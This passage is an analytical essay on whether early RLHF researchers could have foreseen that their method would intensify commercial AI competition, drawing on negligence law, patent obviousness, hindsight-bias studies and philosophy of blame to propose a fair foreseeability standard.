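After Ngo published his history, commenters twice made him reconsider by supplying facts from the period, though he edited the history only once. He originally said that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper, which OpenAI released in 2020. The paper showed that language models improve predictably with size, training data and computing power, and Ngo thinks it did much to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it, and asked whether Ngo had evidence to the contrary. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei led the work and was its senior author.

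He then withdrew the charge, though he still suspected that the second commenter's source was being too kind to Amodei. He did not withdraw a milder remark elsewhere in the history, that releasing the paper was evidence against Amodei having followed a coherent plan.

The correction shows how easily a reader can go wrong by working backwards from a publication date. A finished paper doesn't show whether it was delayed, so a company that waited six months looks the same as one that published at once. The correction doesn't explain why OpenAI waited. OpenAI may have feared speeding up its rivals, wanted to keep an advantage over them, or both. If it feared speeding them up, the correction improves Amodei's reputation but makes the race look more foreseeable, since somebody at OpenAI must have thought in 2019 that publishing the result would have that effect. That foresight would be about scaling,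 however, and isn't evidence that anyone foresaw the effects of RLHF.

The other correction concerned RLHF directly. A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had liked the RLHF paper very much. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and wrote that it might move him "a bit" away from thinking that the work went badly in a predictable way, and towards "it was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight".

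But the commenter had named the wrong paper. Another commenter explained that Yudkowsky was praising the 2020 summarisation paper, particularly its measurement of how summaries get worse when training pushes too hard on the reward model. Yudkowsky confirmed this, saying he had been happy that the team realised the method "breaks down if you load it too much" and then measured how much.

Ngo's reply doesn't mention this explanation, and it is unclear whether he had seen it when he wrote the reply. If he hadn't, any shift in his view rested partly on a mistake. If he had, he was responding to something narrower than general approval of RLHF.

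Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the field, singled out part of the researchers' work as unusually good safety research before he knew what would follow. His praise is still evidence that the 2020 project was a reasonable bet for someone who wanted to learn how alignment methods fail. It has little bearing on whether a race was foreseeable, because he was commenting on an experiment and not on its commercial prospects. His enthusiasm might mean that those prospects hadn't occurred to him, or only that he was talking about something else.

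### Accusations of bad faith, and replies

Ngo mainly accuses people at the leading companies of finding consequences to cite for what they already wanted to do. That accusation doesn't depend on anyone having failed to foresee the race. For example, he recalls colleagues arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than systems built mainly by reinforcement learning. Safety researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to language models through RLHF, which Ngo calls "significant evidence" that the argument was insincere. The inference is weak, because a person can sincerely believe that a language model with some reinforcement learning added is safer than an agent trained by reinforcement learning from the beginning.

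Ngo also accuses Altman of having lied about his motives. He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by using up the supply of spare computing power. Ngo later heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to that supply. The two positions conflict, but whether Altman lied depends on what he intended when he made the argument, which Ngo infers from the later plans.

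The charge against Christiano is milder. Ngo finds Christiano's 2023 retrospective defensive and considers its omission of the InstructGPT result suspect. Christiano co-authored the InstructGPT paper, although he had left OpenAI a year before it appeared. A commenter who disagreed with Ngo argued that establishing rationalisation requires showing either that the arguments fail on any clear-eyed accounting or that they are too inconsistent over time to be explained by sincere reasoning. The commenter wasn't persuaded that Christiano's post met that test. Ngo conceded that he couldn't show that the arguments fail, because they rest on counterfactuals that are too hard to evaluate.

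In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business, announced that Christiano was joining its board. In the discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a commenter wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The accusation is about a pattern of conduct, and it is harder to dismiss as point-scoring because the commenter included himself. But what Christiano chose to do in 2026 is no evidence of what he could have foreseen in 2017, even though people who dislike the appointment will be tempted to judge his earlier decision by it.

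Irving has written less about the past than Christiano. The nearest thing to a retrospective from him is a post, quoted by Ngo, explaining why he joined the British government's AI Security Institute. Irving says that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he still thinks the arguments for this are often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He wrote this after ChatGPT, so his memory of his earlier hopes is as open to distortion as Habryka's memory of having warned. If his memory is accurate, he knew that his work would speed up AI to some extent and went ahead because he thought the benefits justified it.

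## How do law and research ethics judge people after the event?

Courts in negligence cases often have to decide what a defendant should have foreseen when everyone in the courtroom already knows what went wrong. Roese and Vohs note that the law in many countries allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. Critics of the early RLHF researchers also have to judge what people should have foreseen, but without the rules that judges have developed for doing so.

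### The reasonable person

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it, and so caused him damage. The court decides whether there was a breach by comparing the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position. In an English case of 1837, Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own judgement, but the judges held that this was no defence if a man of ordinary prudence would have acted differently.

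The law holds professionals to the standard of competent members of their profession, given what was known at the time. In 1947 a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two patients in an English hospital. The staff had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors did not generally know about this danger until 1951. The Court of Appeal rejected the patients' claims in 1954. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," said Lord Denning, one of the judges. He added that a hospital that did the same after this warning would be negligent.

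Defendants are liable only for the kinds of harm they could have foreseen. The leading case is *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1961 on appeal from Australia. In 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and the manager stopped work until he was satisfied that such oil would not burn on open water. About two days later, hot metal ignited a floating rag, which set fire to the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known the oil would burn. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but that was a different kind of harm, so the company operating the ship was not liable for the fire. Viscount Simonds wrote that "After the event even a fool is wise", and that responsibility depends only on what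 a reasonable man would have foreseen.

A defendant need not have foreseen the exact course of events to be liable. In Edinburgh in 1958, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, a lamp fell into the hole, and the resulting explosion severely burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords held the defendant liable because the workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. The full extent of the harm does not have to be foreseeable either. In 1962 an English court made an employer pay for the death of a worker after molten metal burned his lip and the burn set off a cancer.

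Under these rules, the verdict can depend on how the harm is described. If the judges in *Hughes* had described the harm as injury by explosion and not as burns, the boy would have lost. With RLHF, the harm seems easy to foresee if it is described as "AI products that sell better", but not if it is described as "a contest between Microsoft and Google". Since the rules don't fix how broad the description should be, a judge who knows the outcome can pick the one that gives the verdict he already favours.

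Different evidence can also change the verdict. In 1966 the Privy Council heard another claim about the Sydney fire, from the owners of two ships that had been at the wharf. On the new evidence, the judges found that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a slight risk of fire. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so this time they held the company liable. In the earlier case, the wharf's owners had not pressed the argument that the fire was foreseeable. They had gone on welding above the oil, so if it was foreseeable, they had been careless too, and under local law that could have lost them the case.

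RLHF's effect on the race also came through other people's decisions, including OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Judges are reluctant to hold one person liable for what others freely chose to do, but they sometimes do. In the early 1960s, officers in charge of young offenders on an English island went to bed, and seven of the boys got out and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords allowed the owners' claim in 1970. In Lord Reid's view, liability required that the boys' actions had been very likely, not merely possible.

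### The same flood, before and after

The American judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford students applied this formula to an invented case. They listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. No ships used the river in winter, but ice or debris might lodge under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 each winter, and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator made sense if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

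Some students acted as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors, who learned that the city had hired nobody, that the river had flooded in the bridge's first winter, and that a bakery was suing for the damage. Both groups heard the same six witnesses. The river had run dangerously high in five of the past sixty years, but never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter during his ten years in the job, while a retired inspector thought he remembered four or five in forty years.

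The judge told the jurors to go by the information available when the city made its decision. He also told half of them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the event might have happened differently or not at all.

| Students' role | Number | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning committee, before any flood | 25 | 24% |
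| Jury, after the flood | 26 | 58% |
| Jury, after the flood and with the warning about hindsight | 25 | 56% |

More than three-quarters of the committee members made the choice that most of the jurors called negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the warning failed because it only invited jurors to imagine other outcomes. In the experiments that did reduce hindsight bias, participants had to write down reasons why other outcomes could have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that courts could add this step to the verdict form.

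The groups were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The jurors also worked alone and were not told that the bakery had to prove its case. Students who favoured the precaution gave similar probabilities in both roles, averaging about 16% on the committee and 18% on the juries, so some may have decided on the verdict first and then chosen a number to fit it.

The experiment also can't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that people may underrate a danger that has not yet materialised. And if Hedden is right that an outcome can be evidence of what the earlier evidence supported, some of the shift was reasonable. The most popular probabilities were 5%, which 14 students chose, and 15%, which 11 chose. A juror who thinks these equally likely starts with an average estimate of 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the true figure was 15% than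 if it was 5%, so the juror's average should rise to 12.5%, which is enough to make the city liable. Because Hand's formula has a cut-off, a small change in the estimate can reverse the verdict, whether the change is justified or comes from bias.

According to Kamin and Rachlinski, people who expect verdicts biased by hindsight will spend more on precautions than the risks justify. For researchers, the equivalent would be to abandon projects worth doing.

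### Rules that keep hindsight out, and what they cost

Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, argues that no known method makes people judge an event afterwards as they would have judged it beforehand. Courts have therefore stopped relying on jurors to correct for hindsight bias. They keep some later information from the jury, or they replace the jury's estimate with a standard that existed before the event.

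American courts usually exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident. If a city puts up a railing after somebody falls, the injured person generally can't use the railing to prove that the city was negligent. Jurors might take it as an admission, when the city may simply have learned from the fall. But if the railing went up in an afternoon, that is also good evidence of how easy the precaution was, and the jury may not hear it. Similarly, Marks says he now publishes less of his safety research because some of it has commercial value, but that doesn't show that his earlier papers were careless.

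Courts can judge conduct against custom, a standard that existed before the event. A company that followed its industry's usual practice can cite this as evidence of care, and Rachlinski writes that for doctors, following prevailing medical custom is a complete defence. Jurors who ask what other doctors were doing don't have to imagine what they themselves would have thought. But a whole profession can be careless. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand thought that an entire industry might have been too slow to adopt a useful device. An AI researcher who says that everyone in the field was publishing similar work is making the same argument as the tug owners.

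Company directors have the strongest protection. Under the business judgment rule, American courts don't hold them liable for business decisions that were merely negligent. Schwarcz (2024), in *Corporate Governance and Risk-taking*, argues that the rule should protect directors who used a reasonable process, including a statistical one, because a decision with a small chance of failure will sometimes fail even when the risk was worth taking. In practice the rule protects nearly all directors. They can in theory be liable for a sufficiently extreme decision, but a Delaware court remarked in 1996, in a passage quoted by Engert and Goldluecke, that this exception had never led to an award of money there. Because courts hardly look at what the directors decided, the rule may protect bad decisions as well as good ones that turned out badly.

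Rachlinski accepts that courts may overreact to hindsight bias. The bias mostly helps claimants, so a court that corrects for it and ignores all other biases gives defendants an unfair advantage. Fixed standards can also make people too cautious. English courts once protected trustees, who invest money for other people, only if they chose from a list of approved investments. At first the list contained only government bonds. Trustees had little reason to buy anything else, and settled for low returns.

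Rachlinski thinks American courts showed hindsight bias themselves in trustee law. He thinks this happened because judges recognise bias more easily in juries than in themselves, and judges usually decide trust cases without a jury. Safety researchers who judge their own field's history are in the same position as these judges, because they both choose the standard and apply it.

### What would have been obvious to a skilled person

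In law, the closest parallel to the claim that anyone could have seen that RLHF would work is the obviousness test for patents. An inventor can't patent something in the United States if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the patent application. Karshtedt (2021), in *Nonobviousness*, stresses that this is a judgement about the state of a field on a particular date, though courts may make it many years later. A critic who followed the same rule would claim that a competent machine learning researcher could have seen that RLHF would work by a particular date.

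This imaginary person has only ordinary talent but knows all the relevant earlier work. In 1966 an American judge pictured an inventor in his workshop with that work hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, add that the walls must also include the unhelpful documents, because the solution looks easy if they show only what led to it. For RLHF in 2017, the walls would have to include the other ways of specifying what an AI system should do and the reasons for thinking that human judgements cost too much.

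The US Supreme Court has twice warned against hindsight in patent cases. *Graham v. John Deere* (1966) concerned a plough that could ride over buried rocks. The Court wrote that judges should "guard against slipping into use of hindsight" and not read the invention back into earlier work. But Lunney and Johnson point out that the Court used hindsight itself. Nobody fully understood why Graham's arrangement of the parts worked better until his lawyer suggested, during the lawsuit, that it let the shaft flex along its whole length. The Court reasoned that anyone who knew the value of this flexing would immediately have built the plough his way, and so found the invention obvious.

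In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court acknowledged "the distortion caused by hindsight bias" but rejected a strict safeguard used by the Federal Circuit, the main appeal court for patents. The Federal Circuit had required evidence that something had taught, suggested or motivated the combination of earlier ideas, in this case an adjustable car pedal and an electronic sensor. The Supreme Court also said that an invention might be obvious because it was obvious to try, whereas the Federal Circuit had also required a reasonable expectation of success. That expectation matters for RLHF, because researchers can easily think of training a model on human judgements without expecting it to be worth the money.

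Courts also look for signs that an invention wasn't obvious that don't depend on anyone's imagination. In 1897 an American court upheld a patent on a sewing machine improvement that by then looked very simple, because the industry's many skilled mechanics had failed to think of it in twenty years and one company had since used it in more than nine million machines. Lawyers call such signs long-felt need, the failure of others and commercial success. Lunney and Johnson note that commercial success comes after the invention, so judges who rely on it to guard against hindsight are still using hindsight.

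In patent law, the failure of others to make an invention can be evidence that it was not obvious. This kind of evidence creates a difficulty for both sides of the RLHF dispute. Nobody in Habryka's exchange with Christiano named an independent RLHF team, which a patent lawyer could use to argue that the method was not obvious. But that also suggests that RLHF would have come later without Christiano and his colleagues. If other teams had been about to develop it, the method would look more obvious and its inventors easier to replace. So a critic who says both that anyone could have seen RLHF would work and that nobody else would have developed it has to explain why nobody else did. A defender who says that RLHF was a surprise and that others were bound to develop it soon has to explain why they would have.

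Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested whether knowing an invention makes it seem more obvious. Law students read about a page on a problem and the earlier work on it. One problem was how to teach baseball pitches without individual coaching, and another was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste. Some students then judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Others first learned that the inventor had marked finger positions on the ball or mixed salt into the plastic. Learning the solution raised the share who answered "obvious" from 24% to 76% for the baseball and from 23% to 59% for the lure. Warning jurors about hindsight bias did not reduce it, and evidence such as the failure of others did not eliminate it.

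These gaps are larger than the one in the flood experiment, but the comparison is less well controlled. Lunney and Johnson object that the two groups answered different questions, since one judged whether *a* solution was obvious without seeing any, while the other judged a particular solution. They also argue that students given only a page of information would naturally use the invention as a clue to how hard the problem was. A gap between two groups also doesn't show which one was closer to the truth.

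In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel recommends splitting the decision at the patent office, in addition to an earlier proposal for jury trials, and calls this the only known way to eliminate hindsight bias. Scholars have suggested something similar for accident cases, in which a jury would judge the precautions before learning what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this could fully work, because jurors would guess that there had been an accident. People judging RLHF would already know what happened.

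Fear of hindsight can do harm here as well. Before the Federal Circuit began work in 1982, about 65% of patent holders who sued and lost did so because the court found the invention obvious. By 2005 the figure was below 5%, and after *KSR* it rose to nearly 20%. Lunney and Johnson think judges' fear of hindsight was one reason for the fall. If they are right, many trivial inventions kept their patents because judges distrusted their own sense that the inventions were obvious.

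Another difficulty is that neither Congress nor the courts have defined "obvious". *A Nonobvious Comparison* contrasts this with negligence, where courts have Hand's formula and a good deal of precedent. Its author, Mandel, found that decision-makers in similar positions often disagreed about obviousness. People judging whether RLHF's success was obvious have even less guidance, so two of them may agree on every fact about 2017 and still disagree.

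The comparison with patents applies only to whether the method was obvious. A court deciding whether the salty lure was obvious doesn't ask whether the inventor could have foreseen how many more fish people would catch with it. The charge against the RLHF researchers is mainly about that kind of effect.

### What scientists owe other people

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, must avoid recklessness and negligence. She uses definitions from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one without knowing it but should have known.

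Both definitions include the word "unreasonable", so a scientist who publishes a discovery knowing it may do harm is reckless only if the risk was not worth taking. Scientists therefore have to weigh the harms they could foresee against the benefits, but they are not responsible for results that nobody could have expected.

Douglas argues that scientists who value their independence should accept responsibility for considering the consequences of their research. She is replying to scientists who have claimed that their only duty is to find the truth. Somebody has to consider the consequences, she says, and if scientists don't, the people who do will need the power to decide which research goes ahead. She mostly discusses the consequences of scientific mistakes, such as wrongly declaring a chemical safe, whereas the complaint about RLHF is that the method worked.

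Douglas thinks we can usually tell what a scientist could have foreseen, because scientists talk to one another constantly and their colleagues' expectations can serve as a standard. Nuclear physics shows how quickly those expectations can change. When James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, hardly any physicist could have foreseen an atomic bomb. In early 1939, soon after learning that uranium atoms could be split, many could. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing relevant results, but a group in Paris published theirs. Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction as early as 1933, well before his colleagues could have been expected to under Douglas's standard.

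This standard has the same weakness as custom in negligence cases. If a whole field overlooks a danger, each member has met the standard. Self-selection can make this more likely, since the people who worry most about the consequences of AI research may refuse to do it.

Ethics committees avoid hindsight by judging research before it starts, but they would not have been much help in judging whether RLHF would accelerate AI capabilities. Under the American federal rules for research on human subjects, committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they consider. Their main task is to protect the people taking part in a study, who in the 2017 experiments were people watching clips of simulated robots.

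*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, 2016) begins with a meeting on 31 March 2009, at which six Italian scientists and an official discussed whether a major earthquake might strike the city of L'Aquila. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors argued that the men had wrongly reassured the public, so that people stayed indoors when they would otherwise have gone outside. Many people abroad thought the court had punished the men for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years. Before the meeting, he had told a television interviewer that the recent small tremors were a good sign. That claim had no scientific basis, and people could have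 checked it against what seismologists knew at the time.

### Blame for not having found out

Negligence law and Douglas both hold people responsible for some things they did not know. Philosophers disagree about whether that is fair. In a case Holly Smith discussed in 1983, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes. He meant well and did not know the danger, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal.

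Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued, in work published from 1997 onwards, that such a doctor is often not to blame:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
2. He is to blame for being ignorant only if he is to blame for something he did or failed to do earlier, such as not reading the journal.
3. He either knew at the time that this earlier failing was wrong, or he did not. If he did not, the argument returns to step 1.

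On this argument, the doctor is to blame only if he knowingly did wrong at some point. Suppose he left the journal unopened because he was tired and sincerely thought it could wait. Then he is not to blame for leaving it, for the ignorance that followed, or for the harm to the baby's eyes. Rosen adds that it is very hard to know whether anyone knowingly did wrong, so we can rarely blame people with confidence.

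William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong. In his view, they are to blame if they could reasonably have been expected to know better and their ignorance came from faults such as overconfidence, laziness or contempt for other people's views. Menlove would then be to blame for the fire even if he truly believed his haystack was safe, because he dismissed people's warnings. Rosen can accept that Menlove should have paid for the cottages, since courts have good reasons, unrelated to blame, for making careless people pay.

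The doctor's case is also unusually simple. He had a professional duty to keep up with research, the journal was easy to get, and reading it would have told him what he needed to know. It is harder to blame someone for ignorance when any of these is missing. No journal in 2017 carried an article on the commercial effects of human feedback. A researcher who wanted to know would have had to ask people who understood the software business or disagreed with his plans, and their answers might have been wrong. Hand's formula suggests that failing to ask is harder to excuse when the possible harm is greater and asking is easier, and an afternoon's conversation takes little effort.

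Philosophers also disagree about which kinds of ignorance excuse a person. Elizabeth Harman argues that not knowing a fact can excuse someone, but not knowing that an act is wrong cannot. On her view, a researcher who did not realise that his method would speed up AI might have an excuse. A researcher who knew it would, and sincerely thought this was fine, would not have an excuse if speeding up AI was in fact wrong.

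The hardest cases involve people who would rather not know. Criminal courts often treat a person who deliberately avoided learning the truth as if he had known it. Ngo's charge of rationalisation is less clear-cut, because someone who rationalises well enough sincerely believes his own reasons. On Rosen's argument, such a person is excused unless he knew at some point that he was deceiving himself. On FitzPatrick's, he can still be to blame if he examined his own reasons less critically than other people's objections.

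## What would a fair standard of foreseeability for AI researchers look like?

No existing rule quite fits the RLHF researchers. Their method worked as they intended, and whatever harm it did came from how companies and the public reacted. But courts and psychologists have given good reasons for many of their rules, and those reasons are enough to build a standard whose parts people can debate separately.

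### Whose decision, and what they should have known

A judge should start by naming one person, one decision and one date. Otherwise the judge may mix evidence from different years and blame a researcher who co-wrote the 2017 paper for not foreseeing what OpenAI learned from its customers in 2022.

The judge should then work out what someone in that position knew or should have looked up. A reasonable standard would count whatever a few days of ordinary effort would have turned up. Counting only actual knowledge would let people protect themselves by not asking, while counting everything that anybody knew would blame researchers for not having read other people's private documents. For a researcher at an AI company, ordinary effort means reading the published objections to the project, asking the colleagues who deal with customers, and talking to at least one person who thinks the project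 is a mistake. People are most likely to skip the critic, who may be the only one with a reason to look for harmful effects. A manager who sees the sales figures should also be expected to know more than an engineer who doesn't.

### Which effect they had to foresee

People who say researchers "should have seen it coming" may mean that they should have foreseen that RLHF would speed up AI at all, what kind of effect it would have (companies racing one another), how large the effect would be, or when it would happen.

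It is fairer to ask whether researchers could have foreseen the kind of effect their work had, not just that it would have some effect on capabilities. Almost everyone in machine learning would be at fault under the looser standard, and different dangers call for different precautions. A researcher who worries that people will use a method to manipulate others might add a warning or restrict access to the model. One who worries about a race between AI developers might delay publication or argue against putting the method into a product.

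Courts don't ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the full extent of the harm, because they are deciding who should pay for it. But someone judging whether a researcher's choice was reasonable needs to know roughly how much harm the researcher could have foreseen. Whether the researcher could have foreseen the timing matters only if their plan depended on it, as Christiano's did when he counted on models soon being good enough for debate.

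The judge should describe the effect in writing before weighing any evidence. The safest approach is to write a broad description and a narrow one, and give a verdict on each.

### How likely, and compared with what

Two critics can agree that a race was foreseeable even if one means a 5% chance and the other means 80%. Asking them for a probability exposes the disagreement and makes it possible to weigh the risk against the reasons for taking it.

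If a project would do one unit of good and a fiercer race would do 20 units of harm, the project is worth doing when it raises the chance of that race by less than five percentage points. If the chance is 30% without the project and 33% with it, the researcher should go ahead, even though a fiercer race is fairly likely either way. If the chance is 2% without the project and 9% with it, she should stop, even though the race will probably never happen. Nobody can measure the real quantities this precisely, but a critic who shows only that a race was likely has not shown that the project was a mistake.

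The comparison also depends on the researcher's options, which might have included stopping, waiting, publishing less, or continuing the research while opposing its use in products. And it depends on whether she was choosing only for herself. In *What just happened?*, Ngo advises researchers to assume they are choosing for many more people than themselves, partly because others copy them and partly because people who share their worries tend to reason as they do.

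Ngo's advice doesn't always favour restraint. One commenter noted that someone else in the discussion had used the same reasoning to defend working at AI companies, by imagining those companies after everyone who worried about AI had left. A fair judge should therefore ask what the researcher could have learned about other people's plans. RLHF researchers could easily have found this out, because the people most likely to do the work in their place were colleagues and acquaintances.

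### Reading forwards, and judging successes too

The judge should read the documents in date order and write down an estimate after each one, before she gets to the outcome. This protects her only partly, because she already knows about ChatGPT, but it lets other people see which document changed her mind. If her estimate jumps at a remark that nobody at the time seems to have noticed, hindsight is the likely reason.

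The judge should also apply the same test to decisions that people now admire. Ngo praises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for keeping its research private by default in case it advanced capabilities. If the unpublished research would not have helped AI companies, keeping it private prevented nothing, but it may still have been a sensible precaution. That depends on what MIRI's staff had reason to expect when they adopted the policy.

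Consistency matters most in the case of Claude. Anyone who praises Amodei for holding it back in 2022 because, as he says, he feared an arms race can't also excuse OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT a few months later on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen one. But both decisions were about releasing a chatbot, so we can learn little from them about what the researchers who developed RLHF could have foreseen.

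### Four people at four dates

The table applies the standard to four people. The last column estimates how likely it was that the person's work would help make competition among AI companies much fiercer within five years.

| Person | Could foresee that companies would want the method | Could foresee a race | Could foresee its rough size | Lowest reasonable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author of the 2017 paper | In general terms | As a remote possibility | No | 1% |
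| An author of the 2020 summarisation paper | Yes | As a real possibility | No | 10% |
| A member of the InstructGPT team, early 2022 | Already knew | Yes | Partly | 30% |
| Someone starting similar work in mid-2023 | Already knew | Already happening | Yes | Not applicable |

Every verdict in the table is an inference from the record, and the percentages are rough guesses at the lowest figure that a careful person in that role could have defended. These guesses are more likely to be too high than too low, because anyone making them today already knows the outcome.

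In 2017, the researchers had good results with simulated robots, and Christiano had an unpromising prototype on a small language model. For a race to follow, the method had to work well on language models within a few years (perhaps one chance in five), companies had to build an important product with it (one in four), and that product had to start a race among rivals (one in five). Multiplying these gives 1%, and doubling all three chances gives 8%. The calculation leaves out other routes to a race, so it is probably a little low. Even so, it would be unfair to blame a 2017 author for not predicting what happened after ChatGPT. But the author could have been expected to notice that a way of training systems to do what people like would also interest anyone selling a product.

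By the time the summarisation paper came out in 2020, there was evidence for the first step. The method worked on language models, and some of the team were beginning to use it in products. OpenAI had also started selling access to GPT-3, so an author could have asked colleagues what customers wanted. If the chance of an important product was now one in two, and the chance that it would start a race was still one in five, the estimate comes to 10%. It would have been careless to think companies would not be interested, but reasonable to think a race was unlikely.

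In early 2022 the InstructGPT team knew that customers preferred the models, because OpenAI had made them the default in its paid service. Google had its own dialogue model, which made rivals more likely to respond to a success. About 30% seems to be the lowest estimate that a well-informed team member could have defended. Nobody on the team had grounds to expect 100 million users in two months, since they were improving a service for programmers. But they could not reasonably have said that commercial competition had never occurred to them. They would have to argue that the work's benefits outweighed the risk, or that rivals were so close that the work added little to that risk.

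Someone who started similar work in mid-2023 had seen Microsoft and Google react to ChatGPT, and can't claim that the kind of effect or its rough size surprised them. But the race was already under way, and the leading companies had their own RLHF teams, so one more project may have added very little, depending on what it was. Publishing a cheap recipe that lets new companies build good chatbots would probably add more than improving how one company's chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

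New documents could change these verdicts. If Habryka's messages from 2021 turned up, they could raise the estimate for 2022 but not the one for 2017.

### Does the standard excuse everyone?

A critic could object that this standard excuses each person in turn, even though together they produced what many of them had hoped to avoid. It would excuse the 2017 researchers because they could not have known, the 2020 researchers because they were only improving a published method, the InstructGPT team because rivals were close behind, and researchers in 2023 because the race had already started.

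The standard excuses less than this suggests, because it applies separately to each decision. The odds of a bet that was reasonable in 2017 had changed by 2020, and a researcher who carried on without reconsidering it should not be judged by the earlier odds. Christiano worked on RLHF at both dates, so he has two decisions to answer for. The judge can also apply the test to an organisation. OpenAI's managers could see the research, sales and release plans together, and could have reviewed the risk every year even if no individual researcher could.

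The standard favours researchers who left no record, and nothing can fix that for past decisions. For future decisions, people could agree that researchers who chose not to write down any expectations can't later defend a decision by saying their expectations were good.

Incentives also discourage restraint. Kulveit, whose group in Prague withheld its ideas for improving language models, says people get almost no credit for steps they did not take. He thinks a version of the group that had published such ideas might have grown faster and made its members better known. Another commenter replied that credit for not doing things would be hard to allocate, since anyone can claim to have held back, and suggested charging people for the harm they do instead. Either scheme would need dated records.

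### People who justify their work by its consequences

Ngo expects more of alignment researchers than of other people in the field, and there is a good argument for that. He says that helping alignment more than capabilities began as a background consideration and later became the main justification for many projects. That justification needs a long forecast. For RLHF, the forecast was that it would work, that researchers would then move on to better methods, and that those methods would let people supervise stronger systems. Someone who relies on a forecast like that can't easily say it was too hard to make the much shorter forecast that companies would want the method too. This argument doesn't apply to a researcher who only wanted to know whether machines could learn from human judgements, because that researcher made no such forecast.

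A stricter standard should apply only to the forecast the researcher relied on. If giving reasons exposed people to a stricter standard in general, they would stop giving reasons.

Ngo goes further, proposing that people treat appeals to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalisation by default. He would make an exception for people whom others could trust to expose their employer's misconduct or criticise their boss's research strategy. He compares arguments about marginal impact to a fund manager's promise to keep clients' money in a bubble while it grows and sell just before it bursts. That might be possible, but the manager's buying makes the bubble bigger, and it is easy to fool oneself.

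Lukas, a commenter, agreed that counterfactuals are hard and that rationalisation is probably common, but he didn't see a good alternative. He would rather have many people honestly trying to work out what their actions will do, with some rationalisation, than a community with rules strict enough to prevent it. He thought such rules would demand too much conformity and exclude too many strategies that might do good. Ngo answered that capabilities researchers also tend to concede each point about the dangers and then go back to work because they can't see what else to do. He thought alignment researchers should find an alternative or do nothing. Lukas replied that the comparison fails if alignment research does more good than harm, as he believes it does.

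Lukas has the stronger argument on foreseeability. Ngo's rule is about whom to trust, and an argument that someone adopted for bad reasons can still be correct. The rule's exception for people with integrity also reintroduces hindsight. Ngo cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and publicly criticised it, as one of the few clear examples of integrity. Kulveit pointed out that Kokotajlo had an audience because he had worked at OpenAI. Someone who saw the problem earlier and never joined would hardly be known.

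A milder rule would keep most of what Ngo wants by requiring anyone who says "someone else would have done it" to say who, by when, and what evidence would show otherwise. One commenter thought that people who seriously worry about rationalisation should move towards standard methods that others can check, and compared this to the Calvinists, whose distrust of human nature led them to read the Bible systematically and literally.

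### Dropping a policy without blaming anyone

Marks says he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did. He says that if the policy made things worse, he should give it up rather than argue that this time will be different, but he isn't yet convinced that it did.

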